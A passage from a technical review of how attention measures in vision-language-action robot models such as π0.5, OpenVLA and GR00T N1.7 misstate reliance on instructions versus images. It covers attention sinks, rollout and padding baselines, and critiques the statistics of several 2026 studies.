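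The norm-weighted share fixes the problem of tiny value vectors, but it misses cancellation because it adds the vectors' lengths and ignores their directions. It also counts a long vector in full even if that vector never changes. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to π0.5 and another VLA model. It adds up each position's vectors over all heads and layers before taking lengths, which accounts for cancellation between heads but not between positions.

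### Token counts and padding

A modality with more positions gets a larger share even if none of them matches the query especially well. For one action token in one head,

$$
\frac{s_{\text{image}}}{s_{\text{language}}}=\frac{n_{\text{image}}}{n_{\text{language}}}\cdot\frac{\bar e_{\text{image}}}{\bar e_{\text{language}}},
$$

where $n$ is the number of positions and $\bar e$ is the average of $\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})$ over them. Cutting each image into twice as many patches would double the ratio if the average match stayed the same.

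The 75 per cent baseline for π0.5's images depends on the 200 language positions that Xu and colleagues count, which probably include padding. The code in Hugging Face's *pi0 / src /openpi /models /tokenizer.py* pads every short prompt to a fixed length and marks the added positions as invalid. A reimplementation on Hugging Face sets that length to 200 tokens for π0.5, which matches Xu and colleagues' count. Action tokens can't attend to padding, so padding always has zero weight and doesn't belong in the baseline.

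Missing cameras raise the same problem. According to *pi0 / pi0.5 代码阅读笔记*, notes on the model's code, the software replaces a missing camera's image with a blank one and masks it out. The table shows how much the baseline can shift, assuming a prompt of 60 real tokens. The last row uses the ten-action chunks that Xu and colleagues report for LIBERO.

| Positions that an action token can read | Image | Language | Action |
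|---|---|---|---|
| 768 image, 200 language, 50 action | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| 768 image, 60 language, 50 action | 87% | 7% | 6% |
| 512 image (two cameras), 60 language, 10 action | 88% | 10% | 2% |

A language share of 15 per cent is below the baseline in the first row and about twice the baseline in the second. Because π0.5 receives the robot's state as text, some of the attention counted as language may be attention to joint angles.

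Dividing a modality's attention share by its baseline shows how selectively the action tokens attend to it. The share is still needed because 768 patches with slightly below-average weights can together supply most of the head's output.

### Attention sinks

The softmax makes every head distribute a total weight of one across positions, even if none of them contains useful information. Much of this weight often goes to an attention sink, a position that receives a large weight but contributes little information.

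In π0.5, the marker that opens the sequence behaves this way. Zheng and colleagues recorded attention on five simulated household tasks. In 12 of the 18 layers, the action tokens gave this start marker more attention than all image positions together, and also more than all language positions together. The imbalance was greatest in the second layer:

| Second layer of π0.5 | Start marker | Image | Language |
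|---|---|---|---|
| attention share | 0.780 | 0.012 | 0.112 |
| length of value vector (median for image and language) | 0.73 | 12.50 | 6.19 |
| product | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

The products are only a rough guide, because they combine averages and leave out the output matrix. The product for language is still larger than the one for the start marker, even though the start marker receives seven times as much attention. An analyst might count the start marker as language because the tokeniser adds it to the text, and language's share of attention in this layer would then be 0.89 instead of 0.11.

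Zheng and colleagues also replaced the start marker's value vector with one from a different observation, and the predicted actions hardly changed (a median root-mean-square difference of 0.003). Setting the vector to zero changed them much more, by 0.238. The start marker thus supplies a nearly constant vector that affects the action but carries almost no information about the current scene or instruction. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes a similar role in models that process video, audio and text, where the value vectors of sinks act as a shared bias on every token.

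Setting the constant vector to zero raised the number of successful episodes from 107 to 140 out of 250 in one run and from 114 to 129 in another. Zheng and colleagues could not explain the gain and do not claim that it extends to other π0.5 models.

Image tokens can also be attention sinks. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) studied ten vision-language models in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* and found image tokens that absorb attention regardless of the question. The keys of these tokens resemble the key of the text sink. When the researchers removed this resemblance, the attention returned to the text sink and the models' answers stayed the same. Part of the share of attention on an image may therefore be unrelated to what the camera shows.

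A common remedy is to leave out the sink and rescale the other tokens' shares. *Beyond the Sink Token* (2026) notes that changing only the sink's score keeps the ratios among the other tokens, so rescaling preserves their proportions. In the second layer of π0.5, the rescaled shares are roughly 5 per cent for images, 51 per cent for language and 44 per cent for actions. But the same paper shows that the direction of the sink's key influences how attention is divided between image and question tokens, so leaving out the sink may not remove its whole effect.

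Not every position that attracts extra attention is a sink. Other researchers had called the first and last of π0.5's 50 action tokens sinks. Zheng and colleagues found that these two together receive 5.4 per cent of the attention among action tokens, against 4.0 per cent under uniform attention, and that their value vectors have ordinary lengths. Replacing the direction of those vectors lowered the success rate by 3 to 7 points, while the same change to two tokens near the start of the action chunk lowered it by 28 points. The comparison is imperfect because the robot carries out only the first five actions before it plans again, so it never carries out the last token's action.

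### From a head to the whole layer

Researchers usually average attention over all heads, but each head has its own value and output matrices. Suppose language tokens receive 0.9 of the attention in one head and 0.1 in another, for an average of 0.5. If the matrices produce language vectors of length 0.1 in the first head and 2.0 in the second, the two contributions have a combined length of at most 0.29. If the lengths are swapped, the limit rises to 1.81, although the average attention is still 0.5.

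Taking the maximum over heads instead of the mean doesn't solve this. In one review that Lopardo and colleagues use as an example, both the mean and the maximum rank "popular" as the most important word, but none of the gradient and deletion methods they compared ranks it first.

An attention share also doesn't account for the vector that the action token already had. The model adds the head outputs to this vector in the residual stream, and they may be large or small relative to it. In π0.5, a gate that depends on the refinement step rescales the attention output before the addition, so the same share can have a different effect in the first step than in the last.

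The feed-forward network comes next, and it can amplify a small difference or remove a large one. The bound on a head's output gives a bound on the action only if we know how much all later computations can magnify a change.

Zheng and colleagues' experiments on the start marker show that a larger immediate disturbance can have a smaller effect on the final action. Setting the value vectors of a modality $R$ to zero removes $s_Rm_R$ from the head's output, where $m_R$ is the modality's average vector. Masking its positions also scales up all other weights, so the output changes by $s_R(m_0-m_R)$. For the start marker, masking caused a larger immediate disturbance than zeroing, with an average length of 5.67 against 2.96, but it changed the final action far less, by a median of 0.036 against 0.238.

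### How the attention mask limits mixing

The norm-weighted share still attributes each vector to the position it occupies, but in deeper layers much of the information in that vector may have come from other positions. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each word contributes to the vector at its own position in BERT. The median contribution was 30.6 per cent after the first layer, 14.4 after the sixth and 10.7 after the last. But a linear map could recover the right word from 93 per cent of the final vectors. A vector can therefore remain recognisable as "butter", or as an image patch, and still contain mostly information from other positions.

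OpenVLA's causal order limits this mixing, because a word cannot influence the image positions before it. Changing "butter" to "milk" in the instruction therefore leaves every key and value at those positions unchanged. The same limit applies to other autoregressive vision-language models that put image tokens before the user's text, which is the order *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) describes.

If OpenVLA's action tokens, including the last prompt position, did not attend to the text in any layer, the action could not depend on the instruction. If they gave the text even a small share of their attention, the action could still depend on it.

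The instruction can also influence which image patches the action token attends to. In an early layer, the action token might attend to the word "butter" with a small weight. Its query in a later layer then depends on that word and can match the patches that show the butter. The instruction therefore determines which patches the action token draws on in that later layer, even if nearly all the attention there goes to the image and the image vectors are the same for every instruction.

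The vector at the word "butter" may include the butter's location, so attention to the word can also carry visual information. A large share of attention on language tokens in OpenVLA can therefore overstate how much the model relies on the instruction.

Under π0.5's two-way prefill, the matching image patches can also take in information from the word "butter", and the action tokens can then get that information from the image positions without attending to the word. This is a mediated route, in which one modality's information first enters another modality's positions. OpenVLA-OFT's bidirectional mask also allows such routes, and Shi and colleagues used attention knockouts to look for them in trained VLA models.

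### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a way to trace attention back to the original inputs. Their method, attention rollout, multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers:

$$
\text{Rollout}=\bar A_L\,\bar A_{L-1}\cdots\bar A_1,\qquad \bar A_\ell=\tfrac12 A_\ell+\tfrac12 I .
$$

$A_\ell$ contains the head-averaged weights of layer $\ell$. The identity matrix $I$ represents the residual stream, which carries each position's own vector forward. Each entry of the matrix product sums over all paths from an input position to a later position, and each path contributes the product of its weights.

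A hypothetical model with two layers and one position per modality shows the effect of mixing. In both layers, the action token gives 0.1 of its attention to language, 0.8 to the image and 0.1 to itself. In the first layer, either the image position gives 0.4 of its attention to language, as π0.5's mask allows, or the language position gives 0.4 to the image, as OpenVLA's mask allows. Each position puts the rest of its attention on itself.

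| Rollout share for the action token | Language | Image | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| image position reads language | 15.8% | 54.0% | 30.3% |
| language position reads image | 6.8% | 63.0% | 30.3% |

The action token's own attention weights are the same in both rows, but the share that attention rollout assigns to language more than doubles when the image position can attend to the instruction.

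Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. In the last layer, the rank correlation with the effect of blanking out each word was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On sentiment classification with a pretrained model, rollout did little better than raw attention, and their correlations with gradients were only 0.13 and 0.09.

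Rollout assumes that the attention output and the existing vector count equally, and that one average can represent all heads. It also ignores value vectors, so an attention sink keeps its full weight, and the weights of vectors that cancel out are still added together. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) lists output projections, normalisation and feed-forward layers among the other things rollout omits, and doesn't treat rollout scores as causal effects.

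They also describe a problem with depth. Let $p_i$ be the row of the rollout matrix for position $i$, which contains that position's rollout shares. The largest difference between any two rows is

$$
\kappa=\tfrac12\max_{i,k}\|p_i-p_k\|_1 .
$$

When $\kappa$ is close to zero, all positions have nearly the same shares, regardless of what each one attended to. The rows became more alike with depth in transformers that Biccari and colleagues trained to predict people's age from metabolic measurements.

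For π0.5, the one-way mask creates another artefact, because it means the action tokens' share of the rollout can only shrink. If action tokens give 10 per cent of their attention to one another in every layer, each layer multiplies that share by 0.55, and after 18 layers about 0.002 per cent remains. This decline follows from the formula alone, so it is not evidence that the action tokens' starting contents are irrelevant.

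Abnar and Zuidema developed the method for models without a causal mask. They warned that in causal models it would favour the earliest tokens unless users first correct for how many positions each token can attend to. *AtMan* (2023) reports a different distortion in a causal model for images and text, where large artefacts appear at the last two image patches.

### A worked example

Suppose an action token in a late layer reads one language, one image and one action position.

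| | Language | Image | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| attention share | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| length of transformed value vector | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| share × length | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| norm-weighted share | 8% | 79% | 13% |

This token depends mostly on language when measured by raw attention, but mostly on the image when measured by the norm-weighted share. We also need to know the directions of the vectors and where they come from to find out what the user's words can change.

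Let the language vector be (0, 0.1), the image vector (1.6, 1.2) and the action vector (1, 0). The first coordinate moves the arm forward, and the second moves it left if positive and right if negative. The butter is on the left and the milk on the right. During the prefill, the instruction has written the second coordinate of the image vector, which is 1.2 for "butter" and would be −1.2 for "milk". The head's output is

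$$
0.6\,(0,\,0.1)+0.3\,(1.6,\,1.2)+0.1\,(1,\,0)=(0.58,\,0.42),
$$

so the arm moves forward and to the left, towards the butter.

Reversing the second coordinate of the image vector gives (0.58, −0.30). The output moves by 0.72 and the arm goes right, towards the milk. Reversing the language vector instead gives (0.58, 0.30), a change of only 0.12, and the arm still goes left. The instruction decides which object the arm approaches, but it does so through the image position. Neither the language share of 60 per cent nor the norm-weighted share of 8 per cent measures this influence, because both cover only what the language position contributes directly to the output.

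Masking the language position would be misleading here too. The remaining weights would rise to 0.75 and 0.25, and the output would shift by 0.99 to (1.45, 0.90). That is a larger shift than either reversal caused, although the language position contributed a vector of length 0.06. Most of the shift comes from scaling up the other two vectors, and the arm would still move towards the butter.

If the same weights and vectors occurred in OpenVLA, the instruction could not have affected the image vector, so its second coordinate would have to come from the picture alone. Reversing the language vector while holding the weights fixed would still change the output by only 0.12. The instruction could direct the arm to the milk in this layer only by changing the attention weights, for example by making the action token attend to another image patch.

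## Measured attention from actions to images, words and earlier actions

Researchers have recorded attention in several trained VLA models, and some have also tested how such models behave when they change or remove the instruction. Where both kinds of result exist, we can check whether a model that attends more to the words also relies on them more.

### Instructions with more or less detail

An instruction can spell out each step or name only the result. *Mini-BEHAVIOR-Gran* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied how this choice affects VLA models. The agent moves through a simple grid world and carries out 20 household tasks, such as cleaning shoes or packing books into boxes. It picks from a fixed set of actions rather than controlling an arm. While the agent works, a program checks the state of the simulation and updates the instruction. Fine instructions specify the next small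 step, such as moving towards the sink, while coarse ones specify only the progress to make, such as reducing the number of plates not yet in the cabinet.

Huang and colleagues ranked the instructions by "width", the largest number of facts a planner must track at once to carry them out. They sorted each task's instructions into fine, medium and coarse groups and trained policies on each. All the policies share OpenVLA's basic architecture but produce actions in one of three ways: autoregressive decoding as in OpenVLA, parallel decoding as in OpenVLA-OFT, or discrete diffusion, which refines a whole chunk of actions over several steps.

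The policies did well with fine instructions, worse with medium ones and better again with coarse ones. The improvement with coarse instructions is odd because they leave more of the planning to the policy. Huang and colleagues suspected that coarse instructions are easier to guess from the image. Each one covers several fine instructions, so its probability given the image is the sum of their probabilities. They trained another vision-language model to predict the instruction from the image. Its cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model assigns the correct text a higher probability, was 0.078 for fine instructions, 0.063 for medium ones and 0.047 for coarse ones.

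If a policy can infer the instruction from its other inputs, training does little to make it use the instruction's text. Huang and colleagues call this shallow grounding and looked for signs of it in the attention from action tokens.

### From attention weights to layer counts

Their procedure turns each layer's attention matrix into a few numbers:

1. Drop the markers that open and close the sequence.
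2. Split the remaining positions into four regions, with separate regions for the prompt's fixed wording and for the instruction itself.
3. For each action token in each head, add up the weights on all positions of a region.
4. Average these sums over the action tokens, then over the heads, then over all samples.
5. Divide by the total, so that the shares of the regions add up to one.

Dropping the opening marker makes sense, since it is often an attention sink. But the procedure rescales the remaining attention only after averaging the heads, so a head that puts 90 per cent of its attention on the marker counts only a tenth as much as a head that puts none there. Suppose the first head gives its remaining 10 per cent to the text, while the second gives 20 per cent to the text and 80 per cent to the image. The text share is then 0.3/1.1, or 27 per cent, whereas rescaling each head before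 averaging would give 60 per cent.

Huang and colleagues then compared the shares for fine, medium and coarse instructions in each of the model's 32 layers. They expected the text share to rise from fine to medium, because interpreting the words takes more attention, and to fall from medium to coarse, because the policy stops interpreting them. They also expected the image share to rise from medium to coarse. The table gives the number of layers that show each expected change. The second column, which is not from the paper, gives the direction in which instruction length alone would push the share.

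| Expected change | Effect of length alone | Autoregressive | Parallel decoding | Discrete diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text share rises from fine to medium | falls | 25 | 5 | 17 |
| text share falls from medium to coarse | falls | 4 | 9 | 23 |
| image share rises from medium to coarse | rises | 21 | 5 | 24 |

If each layer were a fair coin, 25 or more of 32 would come up heads about once in a thousand tries, 24 or more about 3.5 times in a thousand, and 23 or more about once in a hundred. Huang and colleagues mark these three counts as significant. They say the diffusion model shifts towards vision at the coarse end and the autoregressive model shows a similar but weaker pattern. For the 21 layers in the last row, they give a p-value of 0.11, which is the two-sided value. The one-sided test they describe gives 0.055, still above the usual 0.05 threshold.

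### Reversals, instruction length and dependent layers

In the autoregressive model, the text share fell from medium to coarse in only 4 of 32 layers. Barring exact ties, it rose in the other 28, which is the most lopsided count in the table. A fair coin tossed 32 times would give 4 or fewer heads only about once in 100,000 tries. The p-value is still 1.0000, because the one-sided test checks only whether the count is surprisingly high.

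Parallel decoding has the same problem in all three rows. Huang and colleagues report that these models lack consistent trends, probably because bidirectional attention entangles the modalities. But a count of 5 or fewer out of 32 would occur by chance only about 6 times in 100,000, and 9 out of 32 is exactly as unusual as the diffusion model's starred result of 23. If the paper's test is run in the other direction, the parallel model has three consistent trends, all of which contradict the hypothesis.

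In the autoregressive model, the text share rose from medium to coarse in 28 layers and the image share in 21, so both rose in at least 17. Attention to something else must have fallen in those layers, and if the text share covers the whole prompt, only the action tokens are left. Huang and colleagues point out that a fall in attention to language need not mean an equal rise in attention to the image, because action tokens also attend to earlier actions. Those earlier actions depend on the image and the words, so a token that attends to them can pick up information from either modality, and the procedure attributes this to neither.

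The instructions also differ in length, which complicates the comparison. Fine instructions average 41.1 words, medium ones 38.6 and coarse ones 33.6. With one token per word, 256 image patches and perfectly even attention, the text would get 13.8 per cent of the attention on text and images for fine instructions, 13.1 for medium and 11.6 for coarse. These differences are small, but they could still affect the counts, which include only the direction of a change, so a shift of a tenth of a point counts as much as one of twenty points. The paper doesn't give the attention shares themselves.

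Shorter instructions would produce both of the diffusion model's significant results even if the hypothesis were false. The change from fine to medium could separate the two explanations, because the share should rise if the hypothesis is right and fall if only instruction length matters. But the diffusion model's count for that change is 17, close to an even split. Instruction length can't explain the autoregressive model's count of 25 layers in the first row, so that count is the best evidence for the hypothesis. Dividing each share by its token-count baseline would have removed most of the effect of instruction length.

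The 32 layers also belong to one network, and each takes as input what the earlier ones have added to the residual stream, so a change in one layer probably shows up in others. If the layers amounted to only eight independent trials, 24 out of 32 would correspond to 6 out of 8, and a fair coin gives at least six heads in eight tosses 14 per cent of the time. The autoregressive reversal would correspond to 1 out of 8. One head or fewer has a probability of 3.5 per cent, so that result would also be less impressive, though still unusual.

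Even a valid test across layers would show only that two sets of averages differ, not that the level of detail caused the difference, because two training runs on the same data can also produce different attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter measured this variation for their text classifiers. Huang and colleagues report three seeds for the model that guesses instructions, but no repeated runs for the attention counts.

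### Removing the instructions

The behavioural evidence is stronger. When Huang and colleagues removed the instructions, the success rate fell by 36.3 percentage points for policies trained on fine instructions and by 20.0 points for policies trained on coarse ones. The coarse-trained policy succeeded in 15.6 per cent of episodes with language that conveyed only the goal, compared with 12.8 per cent with no language.

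The coarse-trained policy relied less on language but still depended on it considerably. Its success rate fell by 20.0 points to 12.8 per cent, which implies about 32.8 per cent with full instructions, so it lost roughly three fifths of its successes. Another possible reason the goal language helped only a little is that a policy trained on one style of sentence can fail to use information given in a different style.

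A second result also suggests that policies trained on coarse instructions mostly followed the picture. They still succeeded in 26.3 per cent of episodes when given the finest instructions, whereas fine-trained policies fell from 34.9 per cent on the finest instructions to 10.8 per cent on instructions of width two. However, that drop may have occurred because the fine-trained policies never learned to plan several steps ahead.

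The paper doesn't name the decoders behind the drops of 36.3 and 20.0 points, so it isn't clear which column of attention counts to compare them with. These results must come from different models or different tests than the paper's table for fine-trained policies, because the highest success rate in that table is 34.9 per cent, which can't fall by 36.3 points.

Attention and behaviour roughly agree if the figures describe the diffusion model, but conflict if the figures describe the autoregressive model. In at least 21 layers, the autoregressive model's share of attention on the text rose both from fine to medium instructions and from medium to coarse. Its attention to the text was therefore highest for coarse instructions, where removing the text did the least damage.

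Huang and colleagues call the attention result a "supplementary diagnostic" and treat it as converging evidence, not as a definitive account of the mechanism. They are less careful in their appendix, where they call the averaged share a "modality reliance score". The case for shallow grounding rests on the experiments in which they removed or changed the instructions, and would be about as strong without the layer counts.

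### Copying language layers into the action head

In *What Makes an Efficient VLA?*, Sun, Xia and colleagues (2026) found a very large shift in attention. Their model has an action head of four transformer layers, which reads the keys and values of a language model with three billion parameters. They trained one version of the head from random weights and another from a copy of the language model's last four layers. The two versions have the same architecture and speed, but on LIBERO-Plus the copied head succeeded in 79.8 per cent of episodes and the randomly initialised head in 72.7 per cent.

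Sun and colleagues recorded attention in the first layer of the head over 128 episodes, 64 with the copied head and 64 with the random head. On average, the copied head gave 23.3 per cent of its attention to the instruction, while the random head gave 5.5 per cent. The ranges for the two heads didn't overlap.

It is tempting to conclude that the copied head does better because it listens to the user. The success rates on the seven kinds of perturbation in LIBERO-Plus don't bear this out:

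| Perturbation | Random head | Copied head | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| rewritten instruction | 86.9% | 87.5% | +0.6 |
| background textures | 97.0% | 96.7% | −0.3 |
| robot's starting pose | 57.8% | 69.8% | +12.0 |
| camera viewpoint | 53.0% | 68.3% | +15.3 |
| object layout | 62.5% | 84.8% | +22.3 |
| lighting | 74.0% | 97.4% | +23.4 |
| image noise | 41.8% | 66.1% | +24.3 |

Attention to the instruction was four times as high, but performance barely improved on rewritten instructions, while it improved a lot when the scene or the picture changed. The extra attention may still help with language, because a model can pass the language test in LIBERO-Plus without using the instruction. A test that named a different object would be more informative. The gains may have followed this pattern because the action head picks up visual information at the instruction positions, as OpenVLA's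 action tokens can.

The attention to individual tokens is also puzzling. The word "assistant", which the chat format inserts to mark whose turn it is, drew 9.6 per cent of the copied head's attention, more than twice as much as any instruction word. It drew 0.5 per cent of the random head's attention. Sun and colleagues left the chat format's markers out of their ranking of tokens. Among the instruction words, the copied head gave the most attention to nouns that name the task, such as "stove", "rack" and "juice".

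Sun and colleagues suggest that "assistant" may be an attention sink or may mark the boundary of the prompt. It may also hold a summary of the preceding input, since the word normally follows the user's message in this chat format and its position in a causal language model can collect information from everything before it. An experiment like Zheng and colleagues' on π0.5's start marker could help distinguish a sink from a summary. Replacing the value vector at "assistant" with one from a different episode should hardly change the action if the position is a sink, but should change it a lot if it holds a summary.

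The paper doesn't specify whether the totals of 23.3 and 5.5 per cent include this token. If they do, leaving it out reduces the ratio between them from 4.2 to 2.7.

Some of the attention to text may be left over from the language model the layers were copied from, since their weights still resembled that model's after training on robot data. On a measure of similarity between weight matrices that runs from 0 to 1, the copied head's key and value matrices scored 0.79 against the language model's, its output matrices 0.81 and its query matrices 0.54. The query matrices, which help determine what a head attends to, had changed the most but still resembled the originals.

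Sun and colleagues present the attention and the weight similarity as correlational evidence that the copied head is more compatible with the language model. They propose a control in which the head starts from the same weights but scrambled, for instance by reordering the layers. If compatibility explains the 7.1-point gain, the gain should disappear. Repeating the training would also help, because the 64 episodes for each version all test a single trained network. They show reliably that these two networks differ, but not how much the difference would vary between training runs.

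### From the first planned action to the last

Averaging attention over all action tokens can hide differences between them. π0.5 plans up to 50 actions in one pass, and Xu and colleagues examined how attention changes from the first to the last. They averaged over heads and looked at the last refinement step, after finding similar patterns in the others. In layers 9 to 15 of 18, attention from the first few actions is concentrated on language positions. For later actions, it shifts to the images and spreads over nearly the whole picture.

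Some or all of the early attention to "language" may go to the joint angles in π0.5's text input, because the first movement has to start from the arm's current position. Xu and colleagues don't separate these angles from the words, so their results don't necessarily show that the robot begins by following the instruction and then relies more on the camera.

Xu and colleagues themselves draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They regard the later actions as less grounded in the current observation, although these actions attend more to the images, because the attention is so diffuse. They measure this with entropy. For action $j$, they add up the weights on each image or language position $i$ over all layers, leave out the weights on other actions, and rescale the result to a probability distribution $p_{ji}$. The entropy is

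$$
E_j=-\sum_{i=1}^{968}p_{ji}\ln p_{ji}.
$$

The entropy of the attention is zero if all the attention goes to one position and reaches its maximum, $\ln 968\approx 6.88$, if the attention is spread evenly. During coarse movements towards an object, entropy rises slowly along the planned sequence. Just before a grasp, it rises steeply and levels off early.

Entropy measures how widely attention spreads, and it only loosely constrains where the attention goes. If language receives a fraction $s$ of the attention, the highest possible entropy is

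$$
E_{\max}(s)=-s\ln s-(1-s)\ln(1-s)+s\ln 200+(1-s)\ln 768 .
$$

Two actions with the same entropy can divide their attention between words and images very differently. At an entropy of 6.5, which is very high, language could receive anywhere from none to about 60 per cent of this attention. If only 60 of the 200 language positions hold real tokens and the rest are padding, the upper limit drops to about 29 per cent.

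Entropy has some value as a warning sign. Xu and colleagues compared planned actions with recorded human demonstrations and found that the quarter of actions with the highest entropy had, on average, 10.4 times the squared error of the rest. Later actions are harder to predict anyway, but the correlation between entropy and error was still 0.214 after they corrected for an action's place in the sequence. That accounts for less than 5 per cent of the variance, so most of the relationship comes from the extreme cases.

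They then used entropy to decide when the robot should stop carrying out its current plan and look again. On ten tasks from RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots, this gave π0.5 an average success rate of 62.9 per cent, against 61.6 per cent for the best fixed number of actions. On LIBERO it gave 97.25 per cent, against 94.88. The method works as long as widely spread attention tends to accompany bad predictions, whatever causes either, so it doesn't require attention to be a faithful explanation.

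### Small instruction shares in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7

Jiang and colleagues avoid some of these problems by using norm-weighted shares, which account for the length of the value vectors, and by counting the instruction separately from the robot's state. They studied π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a model from Nvidia in which a vision-language model interprets the scene and a second transformer generates the movements. In π0.5, the instruction's share was between 25.6 and 27.9 per cent on LIBERO, 9.7 per cent on a real robot and about 1.7 per cent on RoboTwin 2.0. In GR00T N1.7, it was between 18.5 and 23.4 per cent on LIBERO, 13.5 per cent on a real robot and about 12 per cent on RoboTwin 2.0.

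They describe these contributions as weak, which is true relative to the visual or robot-state inputs but not always relative to the number of tokens. The baseline for two cameras and a 60-token prompt is about 10 per cent, so a share above 25 per cent on LIBERO means that the action tokens draw on the instruction more than its length would suggest.

In the same paper, Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, such as one about a rusty lamp next to a volcano. The table shows the resulting loss in success rate beside the instruction's share of attention. The ranges for LIBERO cover the whole benchmark.

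| Tasks | π0.5: share | π0.5: points lost | GR00T N1.7: share | GR00T N1.7: points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 25.6–27.9% | 32.4 | 18.5–23.4% | 44.5 |
| LIBERO-Object | 25.6–27.9% | 33.3 | 18.5–23.4% | 45.7 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 25.6–27.9% | 86.3 | 18.5–23.4% | 93.5 |
| LIBERO-10 | 25.6–27.9% | 13.8 | 18.5–23.4% | 34.8 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, standard scenes | about 1.7% | 23.9 | about 12% | 21.1 |

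On LIBERO, the share of π0.5's attention that goes to the instruction hardly changes, while the loss from a random sentence varies by a factor of six. The loss is largest on LIBERO-Goal, where the scene doesn't reveal the task. On RoboTwin 2.0 the share is about fifteen times smaller than on LIBERO, but the random sentence does more damage than on LIBERO-10. The numbers measure reliance only roughly, because the benchmarks use different robots and separately trained versions of the model, and random sentences are unlike anything in the training data. But they do show that π0.5's 1.7 per cent share doesn't mean the model hardly uses the instruction. A good part of the instruction's influence could reach the actions through the image positions, and a direct share would not include it.

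### Naming a different object

Jiang and colleagues also tested replacing only the name of the target. In each LIBERO-Object scene, they asked for another object that was visible and within reach, such as the milk instead of the ketchup the model had learned to fetch there. Both models usually went for the original object anyway. π0.5 went for the newly named object in 13.0 per cent of trials and the original in 86.5 per cent. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 1.3 and 96.5 per cent. On real robots, they were 10.8 and 80.8 per cent for π0.5, and 4.2 and 94.2 per cent for GR00T N1.7.

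On the same ten tasks, π0.5 succeeds a third less often when the instruction is replaced with nonsense, but it rarely changes what it does when the instruction names something else. It seems to depend more on a familiar kind of sentence than on the noun. The attention share for the original instruction is the same in both comparisons, so it can't match both results.

The models still held the name of the new target. Jiang and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the average vector of the instruction's positions, and these identified the requested object almost perfectly, both before and after the models learned the robot tasks. Because the object's name entered the model at these positions, the result shows only that the layers in between didn't erase it, not that it reached the image positions or the action tokens.

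In a test closer to the action itself, Jiang and colleagues decoded a provisional movement from each layer of the action generator and compared it with the movement under the original instruction. They used one successful episode per model and kept the image, the robot's state and the starting noise the same. Naming another visible object changed the provisional movements more than naming an absent one, and a random sentence changed them most. So the instruction affects the computation, but changing it does not necessarily shift the movement towards the right object.

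The classifiers could also identify the robot's scene from the instruction's positions. Jiang and colleagues had paired the same picture with six different targets within each scene, so these positions must contain much visual information in π0.5. After training on robot tasks, the vectors there varied less with the target and more with the scene. Part of the 25.6 to 27.9 per cent that the measure assigns to the instruction may therefore be information from the camera.

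The measure can also be wrong in the other direction, because it doesn't account for cancellation between positions. Suppose 512 image patches each contribute a vector of length 1 in unrelated directions, and 15 words each contribute a vector of length 10 in the same direction. The instruction's share is 150/662, or 23 per cent. But the image vectors largely cancel, leaving a sum of length about 23, while the word vectors add up to 150, so the instruction dominates what the action token receives.

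Jiang and colleagues say their analyses describe how a well-preserved target name can coexist with unreliable behaviour, but don't establish a causal mechanism. They don't claim that weak attention to the instruction causes the robots to pick the wrong object.

### What each measure counts

The four studies all refer to attention from actions to words or images, but they measure different things, and each measure can change for reasons unrelated to how much the model relies on an input.

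| Study | Attention it uses | What it reports | What else can change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | each of 32 layers, averaged over heads | number of layers in which a share rises or falls | the length of the instruction |
| Sun and colleagues | first layer of the action head | total weight on the instruction | attention patterns left over from the language model |
| Xu and colleagues | all layers of the action expert, added up | how widely attention spreads over images and language | the number of image patches |
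| Jiang and colleagues | all heads and layers, with value vectors | the instruction's part of the total vector length | image vectors that cancel one another |

Similar numbers in different rows aren't comparable, because the studies measure attention differently. The instruction gets 23.3 per cent in the copied action head and at least 25.6 per cent in π0.5 on LIBERO, but the first figure is raw attention in a single layer and the second combines attention with vector lengths across the whole action expert. Huang and colleagues include earlier actions in the total, so more attention to them lowers the shares of both text and image. Xu and colleagues remove earlier actions before computing the entropy, so an action that attends almost entirely to its neighbours can get the same value as one that hardly attends to them.

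None of the four measures covers mediated routes, where information from an input reaches the actions through other tokens. *EWAM*, a robot model with one stream for vision and language, one for predicted video and one for actions, rules out some of these routes by design. Its action tokens can attend to all three streams, but the vision-language and video streams can't attend to each other or to the actions. *EWAM* (2026) argues that this makes the action tokens' attention a well-defined measure of which source they draw on.

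That holds for the choice between the predicted video and the rest. But the camera images and the instruction still share a stream, so attention to that stream doesn't distinguish the butter in the picture from the word "butter". For π0.5, where images and words attend to each other freely, Shi and colleagues tested reliance on the text more directly by blocking the action tokens' attention to it and checking whether the robot could still complete its task.

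## Blocking attention to one modality

Recorded attention weights come from a single run of the model, so they can't show what the robot would do if its action tokens lost access to the instruction or the image. To test this, researchers use attention knockout. They set chosen attention weights to zero, without changing the images, instruction or trained network, and check whether the robot still completes its task.

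### How the cuts work

Shi and colleagues block attention by adding a number $M_{ij}$ to each match score before the softmax:

$$
a'_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h}+M_{ij}\right)}{\sum_{m\in R(i)}\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_h}+M_{im}\right)},\qquad M_{ij}=\begin{cases}-\infty & \text{if the cut covers this pair}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}
$$

A score of minus infinity gives a weight of exactly zero. The remaining weights must sum to one, so they grow. If the blocked positions held a share $s$ of the attention, the softmax multiplies every other weight in the first blocked layer by $1/(1-s)$. Blocking a modality with a share of 2 per cent raises the other weights by about 2 per cent, but blocking one with a share of 80 per cent makes them five times as large. Blocking a heavily attended modality therefore disturbs the head more, regardless of how much information is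 removed.

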